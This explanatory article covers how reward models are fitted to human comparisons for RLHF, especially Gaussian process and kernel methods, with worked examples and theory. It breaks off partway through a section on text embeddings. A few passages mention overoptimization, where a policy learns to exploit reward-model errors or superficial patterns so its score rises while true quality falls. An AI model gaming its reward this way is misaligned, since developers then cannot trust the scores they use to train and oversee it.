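# Gaussian processes, kernel methods and neural networks as models of human values in reward learning

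## What is a reward model, and in what two ways can one be built?

A reward model is a function, fitted to human judgments, that assigns numerical scores to behavior. The behavior might be the path of a robot arm, an action described in a sentence, or a chatbot's response to a prompt. People judge some behaviors, an algorithm fits the function to their judgments, and the function can then score behaviors that nobody has judged. Engineers mostly use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries different behaviors and becomes more likely to repeat those that received high rewards.

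Some rewards can be written as a rule, without fitting a model to data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Nobody can write such a rule for a good reply to someone who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation. Most people know at once whether they would rather receive a blunt reply or a warm one with much the same advice, but they could not turn that preference into a formula. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one. Developers therefore ask people only to judge replies, and use a learning algorithm to fit a formula to those judgments.

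In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of play. OpenAI applied the method to following instructions with InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT made it widely known.

### Ratings and comparisons

A person can rate a single behavior, say from 1 to 5, or compare two and pick the better one. Developers of language models mostly train on comparisons. Their interfaces often let people say how much better the preferred response is, but developers usually keep only which response was preferred when they train the model. The preferred response may still be wrong if the other one was worse.

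People can also rank several responses at once. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but because the pairs overlap, they carry less information than 36 separate judgments would. Lambert puts the price of a human judgment in 2026 at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for one from a language model. The number of comparisons a method needs therefore matters in practice as well as in theory.

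### From comparisons to scores

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two are connected. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has long served to rank sports teams. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two behaviors, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

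Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what one has to believe for the formula to hold of human answers. Every response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator perceives that utility shifted by a personal bias, and picks whichever response looks better. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. If it follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) instead, the result is the probit model, also known as Thurstone's model:

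P(A preferred to B) = Φ(r(A) − r(B)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Once the units match, the two curves are almost the same. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic version to a better empirical fit and easier mathematics.

Both formulas contain only the difference between rewards. Adding 100 to every reward would change no prediction, so comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant. An outcome that scores 4 is rated better than one that scores 3, but it isn't necessarily good.

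A harder problem is that each response is compared too few times. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous language models, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is plenty to estimate each model's score separately. In a typical reward-modeling dataset, each response appears in exactly one comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N. A system in training will also produce responses that appear in no comparison. A reward model therefore has to use judgments of some behaviors to score others, which it can do only by treating some behaviors as similar. Neural and kernel reward models differ in where that similarity comes from.

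### The neural route

A neural reward model for text usually starts as a pretrained language model. The network converts a prompt and a response into an embedding, a vector that represents them internally. Map coordinates are a simple embedding, in which two numbers represent each place and places with similar numbers are close together. A language model's embedding has thousands of numbers, and training determines what makes two inputs close. Developers then add a reward head, a small last layer that multiplies each number by a weight and sums the results into one score.

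They fit the whole by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the weights until the observed human answers are as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. For each comparison the training loss is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function. If the model already scores the preferred response 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it has the pair the wrong way round by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and training corrects it much harder. Developers commonly make just one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

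If the embedding were fixed, this would be logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features, which Springall explored in 1973. The newer step is to let the network learn the features too. Pretraining and the comparisons then determine what makes two responses alike, and nobody specifies it in advance.

Sun and colleagues proved that a small network on top of a fixed embedding will predict preference probabilities more accurately as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true reward varies smoothly over the embedding and that training gets close to the best fit. The guaranteed rate of improvement falls as the embedding gets longer. For embeddings of thousands of numbers, the theorem gives a reason to expect success with unlimited data but guarantees little for any dataset that a company could afford.

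### The kernel route

A kernel method starts with an explicit measure of similarity called a kernel. This function, k(x, x'), assigns each pair of behaviors a number for how strongly we assume their rewards covary. People make similar assumptions when they predict a friend's taste in films. If she loved one film, that is good evidence that she will like the sequel, but it is little help in predicting whether she will like an unrelated documentary. To score a new behavior, the method gives the most weight to the judged behaviors with the highest kernel similarity to it. A robot path gets a high score if it runs close to several paths people preferred and far from those they rejected.

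Most kernels have a length scale, which sets how far apart two behaviors can be while one still provides information about the other. For house prices, the length scale might be a few streets, so a model would estimate a house's price using last month's sale next door but not a sale across the city.

The most important kernel method here is the Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions, defined by a mean function and a kernel. Suppose someone reads a thermometer at eight in the morning and again at noon. Many temperature curves pass through both readings. They lie close together at nine but are far apart by midnight. A GP treats some of these curves as more probable than others, and each new reading narrows the range of likely curves. In reward learning, the unknown curve is the reward function. The average of the likely curves, called the posterior mean, is the best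 estimate of the reward, and their spread, the posterior variance, measures the remaining uncertainty. Comparisons complicate the calculation because they show only which of two points probably has the higher reward, not the reward at either point.

Gaussian processes are also nonparametric, which means that they have no fixed number of parameters and the model's complexity grows with the data. They resemble an estate agent who adds every sale to her files and prices a house by looking up the most similar ones. A neural reward model is more like an agent who uses a formula with two adjustable numbers, one for floor area and one for distance to the station. After a thousand sales he still has two numbers to adjust, though a neural model has billions.

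The spread is useful because it helps separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data would remove, and in reward learning the rest is noise in the human answers. A neural reward model may predict a 50% chance that people prefer one response to another because it has learned that they find the two equally good, or because its training data contained nothing like either. A Gaussian process distinguishes these cases because its variance is small in the first and large in the second. Neural models need an addition to do this, such as an ensemble of separately trained models whose disagreement is used as a measure of uncertainty.

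A model's estimates of its uncertainty can be wrong. They are well calibrated when predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A Gaussian process with a badly chosen kernel can be as poorly calibrated as any neural network.

### From reward model to trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to improve a policy, which is a rule for producing behavior. People compare responses written by the policy or a closely related model, and developers fit the reward model to these comparisons. The policy then answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement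 learning step. Some developers repeat the process several times with new comparisons; Meta documented five rounds for Llama 2.

The policy does not simply maximise the score. The usual objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Lambert derives: it gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). An added constant in the reward cancels out, so it does no harm that comparisons leave it open. Errors do not cancel. If the reward model overrates one response by 3β, that response becomes about twenty times as likely, relative to the others, as it ought to be. This is one way into overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the true reward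 falls.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several candidates, but by the same formula, the size of the differences in reward also matters under a KL penalty.

### Reward models in current practice

A learned reward model that outputs a single number was once the standard scorer for language models, but there are now two alternatives. For mathematics and code, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes automatic checks, such as comparing an answer with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use a language model as a judge, often with a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. The judge assesses each criterion in turn, and a program then combines the results into a score. Such a judge is also called a generative reward model.

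Recent open models combine rules, learned scorers and language-model judges in different proportions. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes using all three. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Learned scorers are efficient and give steady signals, but the policy more easily finds superficial patterns that raise the score. Language-model judges resist this better but are noisier. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic and code, model-based verifiers for science questions, and a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference for tasks where answers can't be verified. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models. The policy itself acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and the developers report needing only a small set of human annotations.

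It is less clear how much better the judges are. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, cites several studies in which generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. Lambert, in an edition dated November 2026, writes that generative models tend to score below existing reward models on reward model benchmarks. Both can be true, because those benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on a fixed set of responses, and a scorer can do well on them but still fail when a policy learns to exploit its errors.

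These methods still use human judgments. NVIDIA trained the Nemotron 3 Nano judge partly on datasets of human preferences, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports newly collected preference data for a model trained mainly by RLHF. A judge fitted to such data is a reward model in the sense used here, while one that only follows a prompt is a reward model in a looser sense. Robotics uses prompted judges too. The experiments in *Position* (2026) include a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, that reasons about a recording of a robot's attempt and then scores each step. None of the language-model recipes above uses kernel methods.

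### What the number leaves out

In this field, "representing human values" means only giving each behavior a number, fitted to particular people's answers about which of two things was better. These people are often paid annotators with written instructions, and Lambert considers it an open question whether they follow the instructions or their own values.

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from uncertainty within each person. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, and all 100 are quite sure of their choice. The model gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. It gives the same difference if all 100 are torn and would each pick A six times out of ten. The derivation above treats an annotator's departure from the true utility as a bias to be averaged away, and Sun and colleagues note that the same formula also follows from randomness in the comparison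 itself. A policy trained on the result leans toward A for everyone, including the 40 who were sure that B was better.

Other values do not fit on a single scale even for one person. Scalar rewards cannot represent the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They also cannot represent the judgment that two things are hard to compare. A reader may prefer neither the blunt reply nor the warm one, and still prefer neither after someone corrects a typo in the blunt one. If the two had equal rewards, any improvement to the blunt reply would make it the better one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a single utility function can represent an agent's preferences when these are complete and consistent in certain ways, but people's answers probably do not meet those conditions.

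When a judgment is split into criteria, somebody still has to decide how much a gain in one is worth in terms of another. *GLM-5*, for example, separates correctness, emotional intelligence and quality at the specific task. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* takes the mean of the rubric scores, which weights them equally. A Gaussian process in its usual form also assumes that there is a single number to find, and its variance represents uncertainty only about the value of that number.

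## How does a Gaussian process learn a reward from comparisons?

Chu and Ghahramani introduced the method in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005). They gave every item an unobserved reward and looked for the rewards that would best explain the comparisons. Earlier programs had also learned from comparisons, such as people's choices between driving routes and experts' judgments of which beef cattle would make better meat, but most treated each pair of items as a separate yes-or-no question.

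The calculation follows Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, which is the probability assigned to each reward function before anyone has answered a question. It multiplies this by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers under each reward function. The product, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior.

### The prior

A Gaussian process treats the rewards of any n behaviors as a draw from a joint Gaussian distribution. The mean is usually zero, and the covariance matrix K contains the kernel value k(x, x') for every pair of behaviors x and x'.

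If two behaviors A and B each have prior variance 1 and r = k(A, B), the difference between their rewards has variance 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r). Their similarity therefore also determines how strong a preference the model predicts between them before seeing any data. At r = 0, the model gives 95% probability to a difference between −2.8 and 2.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 2.8 means that 94% of answers favor the better behavior. At r = 0.9, the range shrinks to ±0.88, which leaves only a 5% chance that people favor either behavior by more than 71 to 29.

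### From answers to a posterior

Chu and Ghahramani used the probit model, with σ² as the variance of the noise in each perceived reward:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ)),

where f is the reward function.

If people gave numerical ratings with Gaussian noise, the prior and the likelihood would both be exponentials of quadratic functions. Their product would be one too, so the posterior would be Gaussian, with a mean and variance given by a formula. But the likelihood of a comparison is an S-shaped curve. When someone prefers A to B, it barely changes the probability of reward functions that put A far above B and suppresses those that put B above A, which makes the posterior lopsided. Without noise, it would cut the Gaussian in two and discard every reward function that puts B above A.

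Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explain that the exact posterior under the probit model is a skew Gaussian process, which extends the ordinary kind with parameters for asymmetry. In their running example, an invented person named Alice likes three room temperatures best, one each for exercising, working and relaxing, so her utility has three peaks. She first answers 19 questions comparing whole-degree temperatures between 10 and 25 °C, none involving 18 °C. With these answers, a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1.5 degrees leaves it unclear whether she prefers 20 °C to 18 °C. After 40 answers, it gives a probability close to 1 that she prefers 20 °C, although she was never asked to compare the two.

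### The Laplace approximation

Benavoli and Azzimonti draw tens of thousands of samples from Alice's posterior. Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation, which takes less computation. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there.

The first step is to find the peak, which means finding the rewards f that minimise

−Σ log P(answer | f) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f.

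The first term is the same kind of loss that developers use to train neural reward models. The second penalizes rewards that are improbable under the prior, such as those that give very different values to two behaviors with high kernel similarity. Chu and Ghahramani proved that this problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one, as it can when training a neural network.

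At the peak, f = Kβ, where β contains one number for each judged behavior. With the logistic likelihood, that number is a sum over the behavior's comparisons. Each comparison the behavior won adds the probability that the fitted model gives to the opposite answer, and each one it lost subtracts that probability, so surprising answers count for more than expected ones.

The second step is to measure the curvature. The approximate posterior covariance is (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, where W is the matrix of second derivatives of the first term at the peak. An answer to which the model assigns a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to W, so it barely reduces the uncertainty.

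The last step is to predict the reward of a new behavior x. If k* lists the kernel values between x and the judged behaviors, then

mean = k*ᵀβ,

variance = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ(I + WK)⁻¹W k*.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) use this form of the variance formula for robot trajectories in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. To predict a new comparison, Chu and Ghahramani divide the difference between the two mean rewards by a standard deviation that includes both the noise in the answers and the remaining uncertainty about the rewards. Greater uncertainty pulls the prediction toward 50%.

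The best-known alternative is expectation propagation, which fits a separate Gaussian to the likelihood of each answer and refines these Gaussians one at a time. Bıyık and colleagues say it is more accurate but slower.

### One comparison by hand

Suppose that the only data are a single answer, that A is better than B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, let d be the fitted gap f(A) − f(B), and let q = 1/(1 + exp(d)) be the probability of the opposite answer. Then β is q for A and −q for B, which gives

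f(A) = q − rq = (1 − r)q,

f(B) = rq − q = −(1 − r)q.

Subtracting the second line from the first yields an equation for the gap:

d = 2(1 − r) / (1 + exp(d)).

It has no neat solution, but a calculator finds one quickly by trial and error.

| Similarity r | Fitted gap d | Probability of preferring A at that gap | Variance of the gap before the answer | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 66% | 2.00 | 1.38 |
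| 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 52% | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The same answer produces a gap seven times as large at r = 0 as at r = 0.9, so a Gaussian process whose kernel treats two behaviors as similar is slower to learn that people value them differently.

More data can overcome this resistance. If n people independently give the same answer, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by n. At r = 0.9, it therefore takes ten unanimous answers to produce the gap that one answer produces at r = 0. At r = 0.99 it takes a hundred, and at r = 1 no number is enough. The resistance is useful when A and B are two phrasings of the same advice, because a single preference between them is probably noise, but it is harmful when A and B are instructions to a patient that differ only in the dose, two tablets or twelve.

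The answer also changes the predicted rewards of behaviors that nobody has judged. Let r = 0.5, so that q = 0.40, and suppose that a third behavior, C, has similarity 0.8 to A and 0.3 to B. Its predicted reward is 0.8q − 0.3q = 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. A has the same predicted reward, because its similarity to itself also exceeds its similarity to B by 0.5. The predicted reward depends only on how much more similar a behavior is to the winner than to the loser, so a behavior with similarity 0.6 to both would get a reward of zero.

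With only one comparison, the Laplace approximation is quite accurate. At r = 0.5, numerical integration of the true posterior gives a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.83 for the gap, while the approximation gives 0.40 and 0.81. The error tends to be larger when many answers favor the same option, because the true posterior then falls off steeply on one side and slowly on the other.

### Fixing the free constant

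At r = 0.5, A gets a reward of 0.20 and B gets −0.20. Adding the same constant to every reward wouldn't change the comparisons, so these values center on zero only because the prior has a mean of zero. The model also stays uncertain about the overall level of the rewards. The variance of A's reward falls only from 1 to 0.95, while the variance of the gap between A and B falls from 1 to 0.81.

Bıyık and colleagues remove this leftover uncertainty by anchoring. They choose an arbitrary behavior x̄, fix its reward at zero, and change the kernel to match:

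k(x, x') = exp(−θ‖x − x'‖²) − exp(−θ‖x − x̄‖² − θ‖x' − x̄‖²).

The first term is a standard kernel in which similarity falls with distance at a rate set by θ. The second term makes the variance at the anchor x̄ zero, so the reward of any other behavior measures how much better or worse it is than the anchor.

They argue that this involves no extra assumption, because subtracting a constant from a reward function leaves its preferences unchanged. That is right about which preferences the model can represent, but the anchor does slightly change which ones it expects. Learning that f(x̄) is zero also provides information about the behaviors near x̄. If B is the anchor in the example above, the prior variance of A drops to 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 and the fitted gap falls from 0.40 to 0.32. One can avoid this by modeling the difference g(x) = f(x) − f(x̄) directly, with the kernel

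k(x, x') − k(x, x̄) − k(x', x̄) + k(x̄, x̄).

This also gives the anchor a reward of zero, but it doesn't change the prior for any difference, so the fitted gap stays at 0.40.

### Kernel logistic regression

It is possible to keep the kernel and do without the probability distribution over functions. Kernel logistic regression looks for the single function f that minimises

−Σ log σ(f(preferred) − f(rejected)) + (λ/2)‖f‖²,

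where σ is now the logistic function and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The norm ‖f‖ measures how extreme or jagged a function is by the kernel's standards. The candidates are all the functions in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains weighted sums of the functions k(·, x) and the limits of such sums.

This space usually has infinitely many dimensions, so the search looks hopeless. The representer theorem makes it finite. It states that the best function always has the form

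f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

with one weight αᵢ for each judged behavior xᵢ. The proof is short. Split any candidate into a sum of this form and a remainder that is orthogonal to all such sums. The remainder is zero at every judged behavior, so it does nothing for the fit, but it increases the norm. The best function therefore has no remainder.

The penalty becomes (λ/2)αᵀKα. When λ = 1, the problem is identical to finding the peak of the Gaussian process posterior with a logistic likelihood, so the two methods give every behavior the same score. The Gaussian process also provides a variance. In *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause derive confidence intervals for kernel logistic regression too, with widths that depend on a formula much like the one for the posterior variance.

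Pásztor and colleagues also turn comparisons into an ordinary classification problem, in which each input is a pair of behaviors. For this they use the "dueling" kernel:

k_D((x₁, x₁'), (x₂, x₂')) = k(x₁, x₂) + k(x₁', x₂') − k(x₁, x₂') − k(x₁', x₂).

This is the covariance between the two differences f(x₁) − f(x₁') and f(x₂) − f(x₂'). Benavoli and Azzimonti trace it to 2011 work by Houlsby and colleagues, who called it the preference kernel. In the example, the dueling kernel between the pairs (C, B) and (A, B) is 0.8 + 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1. The model therefore predicts that C's reward exceeds B's by 1 × 0.40 = 0.40, which matches the difference between their separate rewards, 0.20 for C and −0.20 for B.

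Because the dueling kernel comes from a single reward function, it can't represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe another kernel on pairs that can. With that kernel, behaviors no longer have individual scores that a policy could maximise.

### Choosing the kernel's settings

So far r has been taken as given. In practice it depends on settings such as the length scale, which researchers commonly choose by maximising the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. This is the probability of the observed answers, averaged over all the reward functions in the prior.

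In the two-behavior example, the marginal likelihood after one answer is exactly one half for every value of r, so a single comparison provides no information about similarity. If a second person answers the same question and both prefer A, the marginal likelihood is 0.32 at r = 0, 0.29 at r = 0.5 and 0.26 at r = 0.9. If the first prefers A and the second prefers B, it is 0.18, 0.21 and 0.24 at the same values of r. Agreement is therefore evidence that the two behaviors differ in value, and disagreement is evidence that they are alike. The evidence is weak, since two matching answers favor r = 0 over r = 0.9 by a factor of only 1.2.

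With more behaviors, the average has no exact formula. Chu and Ghahramani approximate it with the same Laplace method and adjust the settings by following the approximation's gradient. They can also give each input feature its own length scale, so the data help decide which features matter. This finds the best settings only within the chosen family of kernels.

### What it costs

Fitting takes time proportional to n³, where n is the number of distinct judged behaviors, and memory proportional to n². Doubling the number of behaviors therefore makes fitting take eight times as long. The kernel matrix for 1,000 behaviors fits easily in a laptop's memory, but the matrix for 100,000 has ten billion entries, which take up 80 gigabytes at double precision.

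Chu and Ghahramani presented the dependence on n as an advantage because earlier kernel methods had to solve a problem that grew with the number of comparisons. That number is usually much larger than n when people compare the same few items repeatedly. Typical datasets for language models instead have twice as many behaviors as comparisons. For these datasets, the dueling kernel takes less computation because its matrix has one row per comparison. This cuts the time by a factor of eight, but the time still grows with the cube of the number of comparisons.

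The main way to reduce the computing time is to use inducing points, which are a small number M of representative behaviors. The method describes the reward function only through its values at these points, which brings the time down to roughly nM². For a fixed M, the time grows in proportion to the amount of data. Benavoli and Azzimonti use this kind of approximation to fit a preference model to a large set of movie ratings. The method loses any detail that the inducing points are too sparse to capture.

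### What theory guarantees

Most guarantees for kernel methods with comparisons concern preference bandits, algorithms that show a person two behaviors in each round, observe which one the person prefers, and try to find the best behavior. The regret in a round is the best available reward minus the average reward of the two behaviors shown. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

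The guarantees depend on the maximum information gain γ, the most that T answers could reveal about the reward. γ grows only as a power of log T for very smooth kernels, but as T^(d/(2ν+d)) for the rougher Matérn kernels, where d is the number of input dimensions and ν sets the smoothness.

They may also depend on a constant κ, which reflects how little one learns from a lopsided comparison. If A is far better than B, nearly everyone prefers it, so you can't tell from the answers whether the gap in their rewards is 6 or 10. When rewards range from −5 to 5, κ exceeds 22,000. Pásztor and colleagues proved that regret grows no faster than γκ²√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a Matérn kernel, this bound is uninformative once d exceeds 2ν, because it then grows faster than T.

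In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) improved the bound to √(γT), with no κ in the main term. Their algorithm works in phases. In each phase, it selects the most uncertain pairs for comparison, then discards every behavior that is very unlikely to be the best. The remaining behaviors get closer in value, and comparisons are most informative between behaviors of similar value. The bound has the same form as the best bounds for numerical scores, so up to constant and logarithmic factors, finding a near-optimal behavior takes no more comparisons than ratings, even though a comparison yields only one bit.

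*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for almost any reward function, including those outside kernel spaces. Its bound for kernels is γ√T plus a κ-dependent term that matters less as T grows. This is weaker than Kayal and colleagues' result. There is still no efficient algorithm for general reward functions.

These rates get much worse as the number of dimensions grows. Under a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν and d input dimensions, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best behavior grows as ε^−(2+d/ν). With ν = 2.5 and two dimensions, halving the error takes about seven times as many comparisons. With 32 dimensions, the length of the restaurant embeddings in one of Kayal and colleagues' experiments, it takes about 28,000 times as many. Long embeddings are thus a problem for kernel methods,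 as they are for the guarantee that Sun and colleagues proved for neural networks.

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, extend the theory to reinforcement learning. In each episode, their algorithm runs two policies and is told which whole trajectory was better, but not which steps made it better. They prove that the learned policy approaches the best one, but the guaranteed rate can be very slow. With ν = 2.5 and ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about a billion times as many episodes.

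All of these kernel results assume that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward lies in the RKHS of a known kernel, with a norm below some limit B. Kayal and colleagues call this assumption very general, since functions in the RKHS of a common kernel can approximate almost any continuous function. But the approximation may need a very large norm, and the regret bound grows with B. If two behaviors have similarity r and their rewards differ by d, the norm must be at least d/√(2(1 − r)). For a reward difference of 2, the minimum norm is 1.4 at r = 0 and 14 at r = 0.99. The guarantees are therefore weakest for people who draw sharp distinctions between behaviors whose kernel similarity is close to 1.

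The experiments hardly test this assumption. Kayal and colleagues built some of their test functions from the same kernel their algorithm used. They also tested the algorithm on 275 restaurants, with rewards taken from Yelp ratings. It had lower regret there than the algorithm of Pásztor and colleagues, but this doesn't show how large a norm those rewards had.

The assumption also differs from the Gaussian process prior. As Pavlovic and colleagues note, a function drawn from a Gaussian process is so rough that it almost surely lies outside the RKHS of its own kernel. The prior therefore assigns the theorems' assumption a probability of zero. However, if the limit on the norm is high enough, a random draw is very likely to be close to some function in the RKHS within that limit.

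## What does a kernel assume about which behaviors people judge alike?

A kernel value k(x, x') sets how far approval of x counts as evidence of approval of x'. With a precise numerical rating, one line of algebra makes this exact. If the prior mean is zero and people rate x at y without any noise, the predicted reward of x' is

k(x, x') / k(x, x) × y.

When every behavior has prior variance 1, the predicted value of x' after x is rated y is r × y, where r is the kernel similarity between x and x', and the remaining variance is 1 − r². A similarity of 0.9 therefore removes 81% of the variance, while a similarity of 0.5 removes only 25%. If the similarity is zero, a rating of x gives no information about x', and if it is negative, approval of x is evidence of disapproval of x'.

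The kernel value for two behaviors should be high if their rewards tend to go together and low if they don't, regardless of how alike the behaviors look. Calling this value "similarity" is therefore slightly misleading. According to *The Kernel Cookbook*, an online guide to choosing kernels, the choice of kernel determines almost all of how a Gaussian process generalises.

### The common kernels

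Suppose that a list of numbers describes each behavior, such as the speed of a robot arm and its distance from a laptop. The linear kernel is

k(x, x') = Σ sᵢ² xᵢ xᵢ'.

The linear kernel follows from assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with an independent Gaussian prior of standard deviation sᵢ on each weight. Each extra unit of a feature is therefore worth as much as the last. If people like a speed of 1, the model predicts that they will like a speed of 20 twenty times as much. It can't represent a best speed in the middle unless the square of the speed is also a feature. A reward head on a fixed embedding makes the same assumption about the numbers in the embedding.

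The radial basis function (RBF) kernel makes a local claim instead:

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the length scale. Nearby behaviors have nearly equal rewards, and distant ones have nothing to do with each other. The kernel is never negative, so a low rating for one behavior is never by itself evidence in favor of another.

It is also stationary, meaning that it depends only on the difference x − x' (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*). This is a substantial assumption about values, because it implies that moving the arm from 1 cm to 2 cm away from the laptop matters about as much as moving it from 50 cm to 51 cm. Most laptop owners would care more about the first move. Using the logarithm of the distance as the feature would fix this case, but we can choose that feature only because we already know that small changes in distance matter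 more near a laptop.

Matérn kernels are local too, but they allow rougher reward functions. In the table, u is the distance between two behaviors divided by the length scale.

| Kernel | Formula | u = 0.1 | u = 1 | u = 3 | Reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | exp(−u²/2) | 0.995 | 0.61 | 0.01 | infinitely differentiable |
| Matérn 5/2 | (1 + √5u + 5u²/3) exp(−√5u) | 0.992 | 0.52 | 0.03 | twice differentiable |
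| Matérn 3/2 | (1 + √3u) exp(−√3u) | 0.987 | 0.48 | 0.03 | once differentiable |
| Matérn 1/2 | exp(−u) | 0.905 | 0.37 | 0.05 | continuous but jagged |

These seemingly small differences matter for behaviors that are close together. When two behaviors are a tenth of a length scale apart, the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.10 under the RBF kernel and 0.44 under Matérn 1/2. A small change in behavior is therefore much more likely to make a large change in value under the rougher Matérn kernel.

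With a separate length scale for each feature, the RBF kernel becomes

k(x, x') = exp(−½ Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ')² / ℓᵢ²).

A shorter length scale for a feature means that people care more about it. Giving the dose a short length scale and the wording a long one would help with the medical instructions that differ only in the dose. But each feature would then have the same importance everywhere, so two extra tablets would matter as much for vitamin C as for morphine.

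### Sums and products

In *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search*, Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues (2013) call choosing the form of a kernel "a black art". They automated part of this choice by searching over sums and products of a few simple kernels. Any sum or product of valid kernels is also a valid kernel, but sums and products build in very different assumptions about value.

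Suppose the robot arm from earlier carries a cup of coffee. People rate moving slowly far from the laptop at 0, moving fast far from it at −1, and moving slowly near it at −1. Nobody has rated moving fast near the laptop. Adding a kernel on speed to a kernel on distance means assuming that the reward is f₁(speed) + f₂(distance). Moving fast then lowers the reward by the same amount at every distance, so the model predicts exactly −2 for moving fast near the laptop, with no uncertainty.

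A product of the two kernels is high only when behaviors are similar in both respects. If slow and fast have a similarity of 0.5, and so do near and far, the prediction is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) − 0.25 × 0 = −1,

with a remaining variance of 0.56. People might in fact rate this combination at −10, because that is how coffee gets into laptops. The product kernel can learn this from one more rating, but the sum never can.

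The sum works better when features act separately, because it can score combinations of features unlike any that people have judged. *Additive Gaussian Processes* (Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2011) offers a compromise in which the reward is a sum of many functions, each depending on only a few features.

### Whole trajectories

As Benavoli and Azzimonti note, people compare trajectories in RLHF, so the kernel has to relate entire sequences. The simplest approach is to summarise each trajectory by a few features and apply one of the kernels above. Trajectories with the same summary then get the same reward. If the summary contains only the average speed, a sudden lurch that leaves the average unchanged has no effect on the reward.

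Another approach is to put a Gaussian process on the reward of each state and add these rewards up. For trajectories τ and τ' with states sₜ and s'ᵤ, this gives

K(τ, τ') = Σₜ Σᵤ k(sₜ, s'ᵤ).

The value of a behavior is now the sum of the values of its states, so the order of the states makes no difference. If the states record only positions and water levels, a robot filling a glass gets the same reward as one that passes through the same states in reverse, emptying the glass.

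A trajectory's length also affects how much its reward varies under the model. The reward of a trajectory with 100 nearly identical states has a standard deviation 100 times that of a single state, so under the model, long trajectories are likely to be either very good or very bad. Dividing the reward by the number of states prevents this, but then a one-second crash makes up a tenth of the average for a ten-second trajectory and a hundredth for a hundred-second one.

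### Similar topics, opposite values

Text embeddings tend to place descriptions close together when they are about the same things. Suppose people rate "steal a wallet" at −1, and an embedding gives "return a stolen wallet" a similarity of 0.9 to it. Noise-free Gaussian process regression predicts a reward of −0.9 for returning the wallet.

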